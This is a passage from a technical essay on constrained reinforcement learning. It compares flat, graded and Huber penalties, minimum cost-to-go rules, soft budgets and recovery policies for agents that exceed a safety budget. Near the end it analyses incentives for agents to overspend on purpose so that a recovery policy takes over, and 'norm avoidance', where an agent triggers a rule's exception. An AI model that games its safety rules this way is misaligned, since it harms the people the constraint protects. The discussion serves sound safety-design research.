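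Something other than indifference therefore caused Safe AD and A-Lag to overspend. The agents may have imitated the teacher imperfectly, misjudged speed limits they had not met in training, or been unable to slow down at once. CDT's much larger overspends would make sense if a network needs an up-to-date figure for its remaining budget in order to stop, but the experiment did not isolate that difference.

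A-Lag's multiplier also had an unexpected effect in Ant, where it made overspending less frequent but larger. With the multiplier held at zero, 21.0% of episodes went over budget, by an average of about 7 units. When it could adapt, 18.4% went over, by an average of about 12. The mean excess across all episodes rose from 1.6 to 2.2, so the multiplier did not simply prevent the smallest overspends, which would have lowered that mean. This is weak evidence that penalizing cost makes violations worse, because there were only three training seeds and nearly all of the accompanying rise in mean cost came from one of them. It does show that total overspending can rise while the violation rate falls.

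### An experiment that would test indifference

None of these studies reports safety cost per step before and after depletion. These rates would be easy to calculate, because a Sauté wrapper already tracks z and each unit of cost. But simply comparing them would be misleading. Suppose a robot incurs 0.1 units per step on quiet streets and 0.5 in crowds, and behaves the same way whatever its budget. It will usually run out of budget in a crowd, so its cost per step will be higher after depletion even though its behavior hasn't changed.

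A better test would change z directly. A researcher could save the simulator's state partway through an episode, make several copies, and set z to a different value in each, such as 5, 0, −1 and −10. The robot's position, speed and surroundings would be the same in every copy, so any systematic difference in cost over the next hundred steps would come from the agent's response to its remaining budget.

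The task should have a fixed length and no early ending, so that the agent cannot escape the penalty. It should also offer both careful and harmful actions in most states, unlike the double pendulum. The researcher would train agents that all observe z and differ only in what they receive after depletion, and would measure how harmful random actions are in the same states. The designs lead to different predictions:

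| Training design | Expected cost per step when z is set below zero |
|---|---|
| Flat penalty, no entropy bonus | No consistent direction, with large differences between seeds |
| Flat penalty with an entropy bonus | Moves towards the cost of random actions |
| Single charge | Rises towards the cost of an unconstrained agent |
| Fixed λ | About the same as before, unless λ leaves careful and harmful actions tied |
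| Flat penalty plus a small price per unit of cost | Low in every seed |

The last design is a check on the method, since its agents do have a reason to be careful. If they were no more careful than the others, either the test would be too insensitive or the agents would have had too little experience of being over budget during training.

Five seeds, the number in the Sauté experiments, would be too few. If half of all flat-penalty agents became careful after depletion and half became reckless, all five seeds would show the same behaviour about 6% of the time, and a researcher could mistake that chance result for a consistent pattern. With twenty seeds, the probability is about two in a million. It would also help to repeat the test on policies saved at several points in training, because behaviour that training does not reward should drift from one saved policy to the next, even after the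 agent's performance within budget has settled.

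## Penalties that grow with the overspend

The last design in that experiment keeps the flat penalty and adds a small penalty for each further unit of cost. The economics of law enforcement gives a reason to expect this to work.

### Marginal deterrence

If a country executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has committed the assault has nothing more to lose by killing the victim. Stigler gives this example in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), along with that of a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. He calls the missing effect marginal deterrence, which is how much penalties discourage someone from committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one. He says this requires the expected penalty to rise at least as fast as the offender's expected gain, so that a larger offence never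 brings a larger net gain.

Under a flat penalty, a robot that has overspent by 1 is in the same position as the thief, because overspending further does not increase its penalty. Stigler also says that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces the difference between what offenders and non-offenders can expect. The same applies to the robot, which was moving carefully when somebody walked into it but receives the penalty for the rest of the episode however well it behaves.

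Legal systems do seem to grade their penalties. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* finds that penalties rise with the severity of the offence, using sentence lengths for a representative sample of US inmates and data on the states over 50 years. This shows how states punish, but is only indirect evidence of how offenders respond. A reinforcement-learning agent's response is easier to predict, because its training consists almost entirely of responding to the reward.

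### Adding a price to the flat penalty

The simplest fix keeps the flat penalty n at every step after depletion and adds β for each unit of cost beyond the budget. If one step takes the robot from z = 2 to z = −1, one of the step's 3 units of cost is beyond the budget, so the penalty for that step is n + β. Without discounting, the β penalties sum to β times the final overspend.

A policy that never exceeds the budget keeps the same return as before, because it incurs neither part of the penalty, and no other policy's return increases. So if the best policy under the flat penalty never overspends, it remains the best for any β.

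After the bump, the robot's returns for its last five steps depend on β and on whether the design keeps the ordinary reward. With n at 10, they are:

| β | Reward off: careful | Reward off: fast | Reward kept: careful | Reward kept: fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −50 | −45 | −35 |
| 0.1 | −50 | −50.5 | −45 | −35.5 |
| 2 | −50 | −60 | −45 | −45 |
| 3 | −50 | −65 | −45 | −50 |

If the reward is turned off, finishing carefully is strictly better for any β above zero. If the reward is kept, β must exceed 2 because a fast step earns 2 more reward than a careful one. This is Stigler's condition, and the same threshold applies to the Lagrange multiplier λ. The flat part of the penalty subtracts 50 from every return, so it doesn't affect the choice.

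The "any β above zero" rule holds for the best policy, but a learning algorithm needs a larger β. If a critic's return estimates are off by 15, as in the earlier example, the error can easily hide a difference of 0.1. An entropy bonus also weakens the effect of a small β. With a bonus weight of 0.2, the best policy for soft actor-critic still takes a fast step 38% of the time when β is 0.1, compared with 50% when β is zero and less than 1% when β is 1.

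A small β is also not enough if the agent can end the episode. The robot that could reach its goal in two steps through the unsafe region, or in five steps around it, saves 30 in flat penalties by going through. If each step inside incurs 1 unit of safety cost, β must exceed 15 to make the longer route better. The flat penalty also favors a later breach, even a larger one. When the robot had to choose between overspending by 1 now and by 18 later, the flat penalty alone made the later breach score 44 higher. β must exceed about 2.6 to make the earlier, smaller breach score better.

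A designer can avoid most of this by applying the flat penalty once, at the breach, and only β per unit after that, with the ordinary reward still off. Ending the episode then avoids no penalties, so the longer route is better for any β above zero. The later, larger breach keeps a small advantage because the robot earns ordinary reward for four more steps, but a β of 0.24 is enough to outweigh it. In a task with negative rewards, the single penalty has to outweigh the negative rewards the robot avoids when its ordinary reward is switched off.

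### Whether the convergence theorem still holds

The second theorem in Sauté RL, on convergence as n grows, requires each reshaped cost to be bounded, nonnegative and lower semi-continuous, and the costs to rise with n towards the infinite penalty. Lower semi-continuity means that the cost at any point is no higher than any limit of the costs at points approaching it. A flat penalty meets this condition if n is at least the highest ordinary task cost, because the cost then jumps upwards at z = 0 as the agent exceeds its budget.

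All of this still holds after adding β times each new cost, if the safety cost of a single step is bounded and varies continuously. Sootla and colleagues allow safety costs of any size, so boundedness is an extra assumption, but most simulated tasks satisfy it. The limiting problem is also unchanged, because infinity plus β times a cost is still infinity. The Bellman equation therefore holds for each n, the lowest achievable costs converge as before, and the theorem about the infinite penalty needs no change.

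As n goes to infinity, though, the grading disappears, and the agent is again indifferent after a breach. A large finite n can have a similar effect in practice, because with n at 100,000 and β at 1, the network has to detect a difference of one part in 100,000. A designer who wants the grading to affect behaviour therefore has a good reason to keep n moderate.

A more aggressive version penalises the whole accumulated overspend at every step. That penalty has no upper bound, because z can keep falling, so the theorem as Sootla and colleagues state it does not cover this design. They note that the original proof works under milder conditions than boundedness, but it then assumes that some policy has a finite total cost from every state. If the method discounts safety costs, a negative z keeps falling even when the agent incurs no new cost, because each update divides it by γ_l. With γ_l at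 0.99, an overspend of 1 grows to about 2.7 after 100 steps without new cost. Penalising only new cost avoids this growth.

### Three penalties and the constraints they represent

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) show the agent its accumulated cost and keep the ordinary reward throughout the episode. They study three penalties, with a coefficient they call λ. The designer sets this coefficient, so β is a less confusing name.

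Their main design adds no penalty while the total cost D is within the budget. When D exceeds the budget, the agent incurs a penalty of β times all the cost so far, and then β for each new unit of cost. By the end of an episode that overspends, the penalties add up to βD. When the bump takes the robot's total from 2 to 5, the robot incurs a penalty of 5β at once and then β for every fast step.

Jiang and colleagues prove that with an infinite β, the best policy solves the problem with the almost-sure constraint. They also give finite values of β that guarantee a weaker constraint. A chance constraint that allows overspending with probability α holds if β is at least

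(best reward without a limit − best reward without any overspending) / (α × d).

The robot's two rewards are 30 and 18 and its budget is 4, so a 10% chance constraint needs a β of 30. This is far more than necessary. If there are no accidents, going fast throughout earns 30 − 10β, so the robot stays within its budget once β exceeds 1.2.

The corresponding guarantee for the average constraint replaces α × d with the budget minus the highest expected cost that any policy can incur from episodes that stay within the budget. The robot can incur a cost of exactly 4, the whole budget, in every episode, so this difference is zero and the formula gives no finite β. Both results cover only whether the policy meets the constraint, not whether it earns the highest reward among the policies that do.

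When β is between 1.2 and 2, the lump at the breach is large enough to keep the robot within its budget if nothing goes wrong. After a bump, however, each fast step still gains more reward than it loses, and tests without accidents would not reveal this problem.

The next variant charges β for every step after the breach, whatever the size of the cost. On the breaching step, it also charges β for each earlier step. In an episode of fixed length, the total charge is therefore the same whenever the breach occurs, so the agent cannot reduce it by breaching late. Jiang and colleagues prove that the best policy under this penalty is also best under a chance constraint at some level α, which shrinks to zero as β grows. Since the ordinary reward continues after the bump, the robot then has the same incentives as under a single charge, and it finishes fast.

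The penalty in the last variant is β times the overspend, D − d. This is equivalent to limiting the mean overspend over all episodes, counting those within budget as zero. Jiang and colleagues describe this limit as a CVaR constraint, though strictly the two are only related. Setting ν to d in the CVaR formula shows that a mean overspend of at most m keeps CVaR at or below d + m/(1 − α). For example, with a budget of 4, a mean overspend of 0.1 and α = 0.9, the worst tenth of episodes average at most 5.

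| Charge for an episode that overspends | Constraint it represents | Robot's finish after the bump |
|---|---|---|
| β × total cost | Almost-sure when β is infinite; a large enough finite β can ensure an average or chance constraint | Careful if β is above 2 |
| β × number of steps in the episode | Chance | Fast |
| β × overspend | Limit on mean overspend | Careful if β is above 2 |

All three divide each penalty by the reward discount at that step, so that discounting does not reduce the penalty for late harm. The correction becomes very large in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a unit of cost at step 500 brings about 150 times the penalty it would bring at the start.

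Jiang and colleagues tested the main design in a grid world where the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each step and incurs a cost of 1 to 1.5 for crossing a pit. The limit on average cost was 2. Two algorithms with the penalty, Safe DQN and Safe SAC, met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 10 worked reasonably well, while 0.001 gave about the same result as no penalty. These results are averages over whole episodes, so they do not show how the agents behaved after crossing the limit.

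During training, both algorithms also lower β by 5% whenever the highest total cost among recent episodes is below the limit, until β reaches a floor. If β started at 10 and the robot had no accidents, β would fall below 2 at the 32nd reduction, but the robot would stay within budget until the 42nd. A floor above 2 would prevent this, but the designer would have to know that 2 is the critical value. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each environment.

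### The Huber potential

A penalty can also rise gently at first and more steeply as the overspend grows. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses such a penalty for tasks that never end. A typical example is a wireless transmitter that must keep its average delay within a bound while using as little power as possible. The limit applies to the long-run average, so a fast hour can offset a slow one. Each step can add to the accumulated violation or reduce it by at most 1.

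The agent observes the accumulated violation, x. Yu and colleagues call it z, but its sign is the reverse of the remaining budget's, so a positive value means that the agent is over the limit. A function called the Huber potential assigns a penalty to each value of x:

- Φ(x) = 0 if x is zero or less
- Φ(x) = Λx²/(2W) if x is between 0 and W
- Φ(x) = Λ(x − W/2) if x is above W

Here W is the width of the curved part, and Λ is the slope of the straight part. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus Φ(x before the step) − Φ(x after it). If x rises above zero, the agent loses reward equal to the increase in Φ, and if x then falls, the agent gets back reward equal to the decrease.

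Over a run that starts at x = 0, the intermediate terms cancel, because each one appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total is

sum of ordinary rewards − Φ(final x).

The penalty for a run therefore depends only on the accumulated violation at the end. An agent cannot gain by repeatedly violating the limit and then making up for it, because the losses and credits cancel exactly.

The penalty for one more unit rises from 0 at x = 0 to Λ at x = W and then stays at Λ. Yu and colleagues chose this shape because quadratic and exponential potentials keep getting steeper, so a single step could bring an enormous penalty once x is large. Their proof requires the reward for each step to be bounded.

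Λ is at least twice the multiplier that a Lagrangian method would need at the optimum. Unlike that multiplier, the potential does not change during training, so the agent's value estimates do not have to track a changing reward. After T steps, both the accumulated violation and the reward lost compared with the best compliant policy are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. The violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero. In simulations of 32,000 steps, both quantities grew more slowly than the number of steps. One of the older methods earned more than the best compliant policy, but only by violating the limit at a steady rate.

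To adapt the potential to the robot, we use the overspend as x, with Λ = 4 and W = 2. The robot keeps earning its ordinary reward, and there is no discounting.

| Overspend | Total penalty | Price of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |

A fast step gains 2. The first unit of overspend adds a penalty of 1 and the second adds 3, so the robot will choose to overspend by one unit but not two. If there are no accidents, it takes five fast steps instead of four, for a total of 20 − 1 = 19, compared with 18 for the plan that stays within budget. After the bump, it has already overspent by one unit, so it finishes carefully. If the bump had left z at exactly zero, it would take one more fast step and then be careful.

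The potential also removes the advantage of a late breach. The penalty is 1 for an overspend of 1 and 68 for an overspend of 18, regardless of the step on which the overspend occurs, so squeezing past the first obstacle is now clearly better than hitting the second.

The credit for reducing x never applies in this version, because safety costs in a budget are never negative. A designer should allow such credit only if later behaviour can undo the harm. A transmitter can work through a backlog of messages, but a robot cannot undo an injury by driving carefully afterwards. Yu and colleagues also let x fall far below zero, so a long run of good behaviour builds up a surplus that the agent can later use without penalty. That is the intention for average delay, but for collisions it would let the agent have several in a row.

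### Tuning, tolerated breaches and very large penalties

The robot takes its extra fast step because the potential rises slowly at first. In the theory, W is √T, or about 179 for a run of 32,000 steps, so an agent can accumulate a considerable violation before it faces the full penalty. This hardly matters when the budget applies to an average over a long run, but it defeats the purpose of a strict budget for each episode. Adding a fixed penalty of more than 1 at the breach would keep the robot within its budget and leave the later penalties unchanged.

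Some tolerance may be acceptable if small breaches do little harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study people who choose how harmful an activity to undertake. They find that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. Their reasons involve the cost of monitoring and punishing people. A simulator has no such cost, so this parallel does not justify the potential's shape.

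The choice between flat and graded penalties also affects which agents look better. In the Ant task that Kwon and colleagues used, A-Lag overspent about half as often as Safe AD, but by about twice as much. A flat penalty of 10 per overspending episode would average 3.6 per episode for Safe AD and 1.8 for A-Lag, while a penalty of 1 per unit of overspend would average about the same for both. If the penalty were the square of the overspend, and every overspend equalled that agent's average, A-Lag's average penalty would be about twice Safe AD's. A designer has to decide which agent is safer before choosing a penalty, and that depends on how the harm from one large breach compares with the harm from several small ones.

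Penalties that grow without limit can also disrupt learning, as flat penalties of 10,000 or more seem to have done on the double pendulum. A squared penalty reaches 10,000 at an overspend of 100, and CDT, the weakest agent in the Ant task, overspent by 111 on average. The Huber potential with the robot's settings would give a penalty of 440 for the same overspend. The total Huber penalty can still grow without limit, but the penalty for any one step is bounded as long as the safety cost of a step is bounded.

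Capping the total penalty would bring back the original problem. If the designer caps the robot's penalty at 100, the cap takes effect at an overspend of 26, and every unit beyond that adds no further penalty. A cap is therefore reasonable only if it takes effect above any overspend the agent could plausibly reach.

How much tuning the penalty needs depends mostly on whether the agent still earns its ordinary reward after exceeding the budget. If it does, the designer must set the penalty for each unit of overspend high enough to outweigh the reward gained from it, even in situations nobody foresaw. If the reward stops, the penalty only has to be large enough to affect learning, but the agent has no reason to complete its task.

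An intermediate option is to keep a fraction of the reward. If the robot keeps a tenth, a careful step earns 0.1 and a fast one 0.3, so it still has a reason to make its delivery. A β above 0.2 makes it do so carefully. The designer still needs a rough exchange rate between reward and safety, but a β of 1 would leave room for a fivefold error.

### Training from overspent states

Even with a well-chosen penalty, the agent has to be over budget during training to learn from it, and a good agent seldom is. If the robot bumps into something in one episode out of a hundred, with five steps left each time, only 0.5% of its training steps come after the budget runs out. Starting one episode in ten with a negative z would raise that to about 10%.

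Whether these extra episodes help depends on the penalty. Under a flat penalty, they give the agent nothing to learn, and with an entropy bonus they would train it to act at random. If the penalty is applied only once and the ordinary reward continues, the episodes would do harm, because the robot would get better at going fast after a breach. They teach the agent to be careful only if further overspending is penalized heavily enough.

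For a flat penalty with a constant rate β, the designer doesn't need to train the agent on a wide range of overspends. When the reward is off, the best policy after depletion is the one with the lowest expected future cost (discounted in the same way as the reward), whether z is −1 or −100. The designer can therefore set the agent's input to z = −1 for every larger overspend, which keeps it within the range the network has trained on. With the Huber potential, the rate changes until the overspend reaches W, so the agent needs training on overspends up to W.

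Some of this practice does not require new episodes. The remaining budget follows a known rule, so an algorithm that learns from stored experience can take a step the robot made with z = 3, relabel it as a step from z = −1, and recompute the penalty and the next z. Yu and colleagues use the same property in planning. They estimate how the environment behaves from all visits to a state, whatever the accumulated violation, and then compute the best action for each level of violation.

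Relabelling cannot supply situations the robot has never been in, such as being in a crowd with somebody lying in front of it. A designer can cover those cases by saving the simulator's state after each accident and starting some later training episodes from those states.

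## Switching to cost minimisation or a recovery policy

A designer can also change the agent's objective instead of the penalties. Once the remaining budget cannot cover the harm still to come, the agent stops seeking reward and takes whichever action does the least further harm. The robot with five steps left then finishes carefully, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward offsets a unit of harm.

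### The minimum cost-to-go rule

The rule needs an estimate of the minimum cost-to-go V_C(s), the least future cost the agent can expect from state s. Write Q_C(s, a) for the expected future cost if the agent takes action a now and keeps cost as low as possible afterwards. At each step, the agent compares these numbers with its remaining budget z:

- If V_C(s) is at most z, the agent considers only actions with Q_C(s, a) at most z, and takes the one that promises the most reward.
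- If V_C(s) is above z, the agent takes the action with the lowest Q_C(s, a).

Barring accidents, the robot can always finish at no cost by driving carefully, so V_C is 0. A fast step has a Q_C of 1, so the rule allows it when z is 2 but not when z is 0. After the bump, z is −1, which is below V_C, so the robot considers only cost. A careful step has a Q_C of 0, so the robot drives carefully for all five steps and ends 1 unit over budget. It would drive the same way if z were −100.

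The rule can take effect before the budget runs out. In the earlier example with two obstacles, the flat penalty favoured the later and much worse collision. V_C there is 3 and the remaining budget is 2, so under this rule the robot squeezes past the first obstacle.

After the switch, the robot abruptly starts to behave like an agent with a graded penalty and no ordinary reward. While the budget lasts, 2 extra units of reward are enough to justify a unit of cost, but afterwards no amount of reward is enough. A robot carrying urgent medicine would therefore take a long detour to avoid a tiny risk of a scrape.

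### Reward as a tie-breaker

If the robot can also stand still, pure cost minimisation gives it no reason to complete its delivery, because stopping and driving carefully both have zero cost. Lexicographic choice solves this by ranking actions by future cost and using reward only to break ties, so the robot drives carefully to its destination.

Researchers on normative agents, which have to follow laws or social rules while doing a task, also prioritise compliance over reward. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) builds on an earlier design by Neufeld that uses this ordering. Alcaraz tests lexicographic learners in simulated taxi tasks and tracks both norm violations and reward.

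The amount of cost matters because ranking safety above reward doesn't prevent repeated harm if the safety criterion doesn't count it. Suppose the robot ranks actions first by whether the episode stays within budget, and then by reward. After the bump, the episode is over budget whatever the robot does, so reward decides and the robot finishes fast. This is worse than a flat penalty, which at least removes the reward for speed. If the robot instead ranks actions first by how much further cost they incur, it chooses the careful finish, which incurs 5 units less.

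Exact ties are rare when an agent learns its cost estimates. If the network estimates a future cost of 0.02 for stopping and 0.03 for driving carefully, the robot stops, even though the difference is only noise. A common solution is to treat actions within some tolerance δ as tied. Alcaraz compares a strict lexicographic learner with a variant called δ-lexicographic selection. For the robot, a δ of 0.5 would make stopping and careful driving count as tied but still exclude fast steps. A δ of 1 would allow fast steps every time, adding 5 units of cost.

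### Keeping the agent where safe actions exist

Ideally the agent would never reach a state where the budget is too small. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) build a method around this aim for problems with an average constraint. The method relies on their safety set, the states whose V_C is within the budget. They call an action safe if its Q_C is within the budget, and they prove that every state in the set has at least one safe action. This is because V_C is the lowest Q_C of any action in the state, so when V_C is within the budget, the action with the lowest Q_C is safe.

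In a deterministic environment, safe actions also keep the agent in the set. Without discounting, an action that costs c and leads to state s′ has Q_C equal to c + V_C(s′). If this is at most z, then V_C(s′) is at most z − c, the budget left after the action.

This argument fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot has 1 unit of budget left and turns into a street that is equally likely to be empty or crowded. Getting through the crowd costs at least 2, while the empty street need not cost anything. The minimum expected cost is 1, so turning in counts as safe, but if the street is crowded, the robot has no safe action left. It could then switch to minimising cost and incur a cost of 2. If the street is empty, however, the robot may still use its 1 unit on a fast step. The average cost is then 1.5, which is over the limit.

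Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by tracking a different quantity, which they call a soft budget. After each step,

new budget = V_C(s′) + (old budget − Q_C(s, a)) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, the soft budget becomes 2 in the crowd and 0 in the empty street, so the average cost is exactly 1. They prove that an agent that takes only safe actions under this update never leaves the safety set and always meets the average constraint, provided the constraint is achievable from the start.

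The slack is the difference between the soft budget and V_C, which is the cost the agent can still incur by choice. The formula implies that the slack shrinks only when the agent picks an action with more than the minimum expected cost, so accidents don't reduce it. If the robot has a slack of 2 and somebody walks into it on a careful step, the slack is still 2. The robot can then take two more fast steps and finish with a total cost of 7. This is acceptable under an average constraint, because the calculation already includes the expected cost of accidents, but it does not enforce a budget that applies to each episode.

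*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same kind of update. It pairs each state with a risk budget, the expected cost that the agent may incur from that point on. The agent's network outputs a probability for each action and an allowance for the cost that follows. If the average allowance is larger than the risk budget, a component called the shield shifts probability to a backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, until the average is within the budget. Suppose the robot has a risk budget of 0.4 and its network assigns a probability of 100% to a fast step. The shield lets the robot go fast with a probability of 40% and makes it drive carefully otherwise.

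ProSh explicitly requires the agent to play only the backup action when its risk budget is below the estimated minimum cost. This rule rarely applies, because under the update formula an agent that starts with enough budget stays at or above the minimum however unlucky it is, unless training revises the cost estimates during the episode. If the budget falls below the minimum, the same formula keeps it there, so the agent plays backup actions until the episode ends.

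In tests on two simulated tasks, Hamel-de le Court and colleagues found that ProSh kept costs low throughout training. Only Sauté PPO was comparably safe, and it earned less reward. The comparison used total cost per episode, so it does not show how either agent behaved after exceeding its safety budget.

### What remains when no action is safe

For problems with a known model, Brahmanage and Kumar's algorithm includes the fallback from the minimum cost-to-go rule, which takes the action with the lowest Q_C when the agent is outside the safety set. They added it because the algorithm rounds budgets to a grid, and rounding errors can push an agent out of the set.

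The offline version, which learns only from recorded data, has no such fallback. During training, it gives each recorded action a random budget at least as large as the action's Q_C, so the network never trains with too small a budget. During use, the published procedure drops the soft budget and works from the actual cost so far. It spreads the remaining budget over the remaining steps and passes the result to the network. For the robot after the bump, with γ at 0.99, the result is −0.98. The network has never trained on a negative budget, and nothing in the procedure overrides the action it outputs.

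This version's mean cost was below the limit in all 38 benchmark tasks, and it averaged 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. But in the PointButton1 task, the mean was 79% of the limit and the standard deviation was 210%. If every result had been within the limit, the standard deviation could not have been above 50%, so some results must have been well over the limit.

A barrier function gives an agent even less guidance once no safe action remains. Castellano and colleagues add to each action's value a term that is 0 if the agent is certain to keep its damage within the remaining budget, and minus infinity otherwise. This separates safety from reward, because unsafe actions are ruled out and the others keep their ordinary values. If every action is unsafe, however, they all have a value of minus infinity and the agent is indifferent between them. This can happen while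 the agent still has budget left. In the example with the two obstacles, the barrier function gives the same value to the collision with a cost of 3 and the one with a cost of 20.

The minimal budget, on which the barrier is based, would be more useful than the barrier itself. Castellano and colleagues define an action's minimal budget as the smallest budget with which the agent can take that action and be certain to stay within the limit. They use it only to rule actions out, but a designer could also have the agent take the action with the lowest minimal budget when the remaining budget is too small for any action. The robot would then choose the smaller collision.

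This fallback uses the worst case, which can hide differences that matter. In this setup, each step does at most one unit of damage. If somebody could walk into the robot at any moment, however it drives, the worst case over five steps is 5 units for both careful and fast driving. Minimising expected cost still favours careful driving, because it makes accidents less likely.

The all-or-nothing view also limits what an agent learns. In their companion paper, Castellano and colleagues study a set of slot machines, some or all of which can do damage. In the strictest version, the algorithm permanently discards a machine the first time it does damage. A machine that does damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ pulls on average, so the algorithm finds dangerous machines quickly. If every machine is unsafe, the algorithm eventually discards them all without learning which ones do damage 1% of the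 time and which do so 90%.

Other methods give the agent an explicit goal outside the safe set. FISOR, an offline method by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), uses a safety signal h that is above zero in unsafe states. As *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes it, FISOR estimates the lowest peak of h that any policy can achieve from each state, and treats the state as safe if this peak is at or below zero. In other states, its policy ignores reward and tries to lower the peak. This goal doesn't account for duration, so a route with one step at the peak is no better than a route with twenty. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, FISOR was the only method to meet the safety limit on every task.

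RESPO, which Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to the minimum cost-to-go rule. In states from which some policy can avoid all violations, the agent seeks reward without violations. From any other state, it aims to return to those states with the lowest discounted total of violations. Ganai and colleagues report that RESPO combined reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with.

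A designer can also train a recovery policy, a separate policy that takes over in unsafe states and aims only to reduce further cost. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) first train a model on recorded violations to estimate the probability that an action leads to a violation. When the task policy proposes an action for which this probability is too high, the recovery policy acts instead and picks one for which it is low. In simulations and on a physical robot, the two policies together achieved more successes per violation than earlier methods.

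Its recovery policy is designed to take over before a violation. The risk estimate counts only the first violation, so once a state is in violation, every action has a risk of 1, which gives the policy no basis for choosing between them. To help after the budget runs out, the policy would need to be trained on expected future cost instead.

### Switching the training update

Some algorithms switch between raising reward and lowering cost from one training update to the next, rather than within an episode. CPO (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) also appeared in the Sauté experiments. If no policy within reach of a single update meets the limit on average cost, CPO makes a recovery update that only lowers average cost. CRPO (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) checks the average cost before each update. If it exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, the update lowers cost, and otherwise it raises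 reward.

Neither algorithm reacts when a single episode exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 4 and a batch has 100 episodes. If 99 of them have a cost of 3.9 and the other has a cost of 10, the average is 3.96, so the next update optimises for reward. A robot that bumps into somebody during an episode also keeps following the policy it started with.

Over many updates, alternating has much the same effect as a Lagrange multiplier. If two thirds of CRPO's updates lower cost, one third raise reward and all have the same small step size, the policy moves roughly as it would with a multiplier of 2 on cost. Careful and fast steps tie for the robot at exactly this multiplier. The table compares these designs for the robot after the bump, and the soft-budget row assumes a slack of 2.

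| Design | When it switches | What it pursues then | Robot's last five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost-to-go, actual budget | When V_C is above z | Lowest expected future cost | Careful |
| Soft budget, including ProSh | Not in response to an accident | Still reward | Up to two fast steps |
| Barrier function | When no action is certain to stay within budget | Nothing, because all actions tie | No preference |
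| CPO or CRPO | Between updates, when average cost is too high | Lower average cost | Depends on the balance of updates |

### Wrong cost estimates

Every switch within an episode depends on an estimate of future cost, and small errors can add up. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues prove that ProSh's expected cost never exceeds the initial risk budget by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the estimated minimum cost. If γ is 0.99 and Δ is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 20 units, five times the robot's budget. *ProSh* (2025), the full version of the paper, suggests future work on a safety margin that adapts to the accuracy of the estimates.

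Brahmanage and Kumar tested the effect of poor estimates by stopping the training of their cost critic early. They describe the effect as minor, and the increase in cost was modest on four of the six tasks. On CarCircle1, however, the mean cost rose from 50% of the limit with full training to 279% of the limit with a fifth of the training. It rose similarly on CarCircle2.

Estimates of a minimum also tend to be too low. The critic's τ setting controls how close its estimate comes to the lowest cost among the recorded actions. At 0.5 the estimate is an average, and smaller values bring it nearer to the minimum, which makes more actions appear to fit within the safety budget. In seven of the eight tasks where Brahmanage and Kumar varied τ, cost was lower at 0.4 than at 0.2. But raising τ is not a dependable fix. In the remaining task, BallRun, cost rose from 7% of the limit to 379%, and in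 DroneRun, one of the seven, both cost and reward fell to zero.

Unlike a policy that must learn from penalties after depletion, a cost critic can learn about collisions from episodes that never went over the limit, because V_C doesn't depend on the remaining budget. It still needs data from the relevant situations. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained an agent on about 125,000 recorded ship journeys through the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 for each step within 555 metres of another vessel. In the most congested scenarios, the original ships were that close 30% of the time, and the trained agent reduced this to 26%. The data therefore contains plenty of near encounters but presumably very few collisions, so an agent that had just had a collision would be guessing.

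### Recoveries that incur cost

The action with the lowest immediate cost sometimes leads to a higher total cost. Suppose the robot has stopped in a busy doorway, where people bump into it at an average cost of 0.5 per step. It can stay, or push through the crowd at a cost of 1 and be safe afterwards. With five steps left, staying costs 2.5 on average. A rule that minimises only the next step's cost would keep the robot in the doorway, and so would a rule that forbids any action with a cost once the budget is gone.

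The minimum cost-to-go gives the right answer here because it adds up the whole future, but heavy discounting can make it wrong. If each step counts half as much as the one before, staying has a discounted total of about 0.97, and the robot stays where it is. The same error would be more serious for a plane that has used up its safety budget on the approach, because landing concentrates risk in the next few minutes, while staying in the air spreads it over a longer period.

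### Overspending to be rescued

A good recovery policy can encourage the budget violations it is meant to correct. Suppose the designer leaves out the filter on actions and has a recovery policy take over when z falls below zero, while the robot keeps earning its ordinary reward. The robot uses up its budget in four fast steps. If it takes a fifth fast step, the recovery policy takes the remaining five steps carefully, and the total reward is 20, compared with 18 for the best plan within budget.

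The size of the breach doesn't affect the robot's choice either. If the fifth step could be a shortcut with a reward of 4 and a cost of 50, the total would be 21, so the robot would take the shortcut. Switching off the reward during the rescue only delays the breach until the end of the episode, when the robot has no later reward to lose.

Recovery RL's training creates a version of this incentive. When the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm credits the outcome to the action that the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns as if rescues were part of the environment. This discourages risky proposals if rescues slow the task down, but could encourage them if the recovery policy makes progress on the task.

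Alcaraz calls a related problem in normative agents "norm avoidance". Many norms have exceptions, and an agent may learn to bring about an exception so that the norm no longer applies. An agent that exceeds its safety budget to trigger a rescue likewise exploits the condition under which its rules change.

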